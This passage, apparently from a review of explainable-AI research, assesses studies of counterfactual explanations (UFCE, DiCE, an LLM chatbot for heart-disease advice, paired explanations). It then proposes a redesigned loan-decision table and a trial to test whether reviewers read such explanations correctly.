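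*The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) appears to give more encouraging evidence for user input. In another version of the alien game, players set limits on the number of leaves of each plant, and an algorithm searched within those limits for a healthier diet. Of the 70 players with usable data, 20 received explanations from a method called UFCE, 26 received them from DiCE and 24 received none. UFCE looks for the nearest workable change to one, two or three attributes, accounting for how the attributes are related.

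Players given UFCE explanations scored higher than those given DiCE explanations (p = .022), and both groups scored higher than players given none. But the comparison doesn't show that user input helps, because players gave the same kind of input to both methods. The scores may not measure learning either. The game fed the alien the diet that the algorithm had found, so a method that finds good diets more often would raise the score even if players learned nothing. When players had to name the plants that mattered, the UFCE and DiCE groups did about equally well.

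Players also rated UFCE better on four of the 16 questions comparing the two methods, including confidence in the suggestions (3.95 against 3.57 out of 5), but none of these differences would remain significant after a standard correction for 16 comparisons. Players with UFCE reported using the suggestions more. That was sensible in this game, but a reviewer who follows suggestions more readily may also follow more wrong ones.

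### Adding a conversational assistant

*Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025) presents a chatbot that turns DiCE counterfactuals into advice on lowering the risk of heart disease. The chatbot uses a large language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to explain each recommendation, and users can object that a change is impractical and ask for another. The screen also has charts comparing each health measure with recommended values.

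Thirty-four people used the chatbot in the role of patients. Of these, 82% correctly identified what was raising a patient's risk, 94% found a way to lower it, and 88% worked out the effect of a particular change. They rated the explanations 11.5 out of 15 for understandability. These are good results, but everyone used the chatbot, so the study can't show whether it made the counterfactuals clearer than a table would have.

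The 20 participants who had used chatbots before scored about 19% higher on the tasks than the 14 novices (p = .006). They were also more likely to check the recommendations against the charts (65% vs. 29%), although both groups trusted the chatbot about equally. Bhattacharya and colleagues see this as a possible sign of overreliance among novices. However, they did not measure overreliance directly, and they found no invented or harmful answers in the conversations that participants could have wrongly accepted.

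One of their safeguards would be risky for reviewers. They recommend letting the algorithm change only things the patient can control, then removing any advice that makes no sense. Their example is a model that would lower a young, overweight patient's risk score if the patient exercised less. Hiding that advice protects the patient, but the advice may be the most useful information for a doctor deciding whether to trust the model, because it suggests that the model has learned something false. A chatbot for reviewers should point out such a change instead of removing it.

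### Pairing a counterfactual with a second explanation

In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) propose a way to prevent the misreadings they found in their earlier disease-risk experiment. The designer lists what an explanation includes and what it leaves out, works out which gaps people are likely to fill with wrong guesses, and adds a second explanation that covers those gaps.

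They express the value of the second explanation, *Y*, when people already have the first, *X*, as

IG(*Y*, *X*) = *H*(*Y*) − *I*(*X*; *Y*)

Here *H*(*Y*) is the amount of understandable information in *Y*, and *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the information *X* and *Y* share. The gain should be large, but the overlap should not be zero, or people will struggle to connect the two. The paper suggests rough measures of *H*, such as an explanation's length or its number of attributes, but doesn't fix a unit, so the formula is more useful for thinking about a design than for calculating a result.

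By this reasoning, a counterfactual goes best with a feature-based explanation of the same case, because that explanation corrects the impression that the attributes in the counterfactual must be the most important. A rule would add too little because, like the counterfactual, it describes the values that determine the output. A ranking of attributes for the model as a whole would be too far removed from the individual case.

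Xuan and colleagues had not yet tested such pairs on people. Cau and Spano also recommend combining styles, but they had not tested such pairs on people either. The closest test is Lee and Chew's study of stroke assessments, where adding counterfactuals to a feature chart made people warier of both correct and incorrect outputs. Pairing may prevent some misreadings, but it gives people more to read.

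### Redesigning the loan table

The loan experiment's table had one row for each altered application, while the redesign below has one for each attribute. It uses the earlier invented example of Ben, whose counterfactual was that he would have been approved if he had applied online for £13,000. This led the reviewer to blame the phone call and wrongly overrule the rejection.

**Output: reject. Score 0.26; approval needs 0.50. The last column shows tests of the system, not facts about Ben.**

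| Attribute | Ben's application | Effect on score | Change that would be enough by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | One | −0.31 | None missed |
| How he applied | Phone | −0.12 | None: still rejected if online |
| Income | £30,000 | +0.10 | £42,000 or more |
| Loan | £16,000 | −0.07 | £9,142 or less |

The reviewer can now see that the missed payment counted most and that applying online would not have prevented Ben's rejection. For Amir, whose rejection depended on the phone call, the last column of the same row would read "Online". The reviewer could then overrule Amir's rejection and leave Ben's in place. If no single change was enough for an applicant, the table would need an extra row showing the smallest combination of changes that would be enough.

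The evidence for these changes varies:

| Change | Evidence | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Change one attribute at a time | Liedeker and colleagues found similar ratings for one, two and three changes, so the reason for this is only that it separates the effects | Ratings |
| Give ranges instead of exact values | VanNostrand and colleagues' participants understood ranges much better than exact values | Objective understanding and ratings |
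| Add each attribute's effect on the score | Xuan and colleagues propose it; Lee and Chew's similar combination had mixed results | Decisions, but by only 17 people |
| Mark changes that are not enough | Many people in the disease-risk experiment wrongly thought that half of a two-part change would be enough | Objective understanding |
| Let every attribute change | In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, only counterfactuals that could change any attribute helped with the model's mistakes | Accuracy of predictions about defendants |
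| Label the changes as hypothetical | All eight judges in Yacoby and colleagues' study at first mistook them for facts | Observed behaviour |
| Leave out sliders | Kölmel and colleagues found more effort and no better understanding | Objective understanding and workload |

Some of these changes could backfire. The entry "still rejected if online" resembles the "even if" explanations that people found harder to follow as they grew longer. A label may not prevent confusion, since some of the judges kept misreading the counterfactuals even after training. Ranges may also make people rely more on the system's outputs, as they did in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, and some of those outputs could be wrong.

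Ben's ranges are exact because the invented bank uses a simple formula. With a random forest like the one in the loan experiment, a £9,000 loan might be approved and an £8,000 loan rejected, so the software would have to test the whole range before displaying it.

A trial should compare the redesigned table with the original one and with the system's output alone. The output-only group is essential because the original table may never have improved accuracy, in which case there would be no benefit to keep. The researchers would have to record how often people in each group followed right outputs and how often they followed wrong ones. They should also ask for ratings, time each decision, and test whether people read the table correctly, for example by asking whether applying online would have been enough for Ben.

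The wrong outputs should come from many loan applications, including some whose counterfactuals look sensible. Otherwise the result could again depend on three applications.

To show that accuracy had been maintained, the researchers would have to choose the largest loss they could accept and rule out a larger one. A non-significant difference between the two tables would not be enough. In the loan experiment, the standard error for accuracy was about 4 percentage points with 48 people per group. If the tables were equally good, an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of more than 5 points would require about 240 people per group, each making eight decisions. Doing the same for wrong outputs alone would require nearly 700 per group if each person saw only three of them, so showing each person more would reduce the number of people needed. These figures assume that people are right about half the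 time, and they leave out differences between applications, which would increase the numbers.
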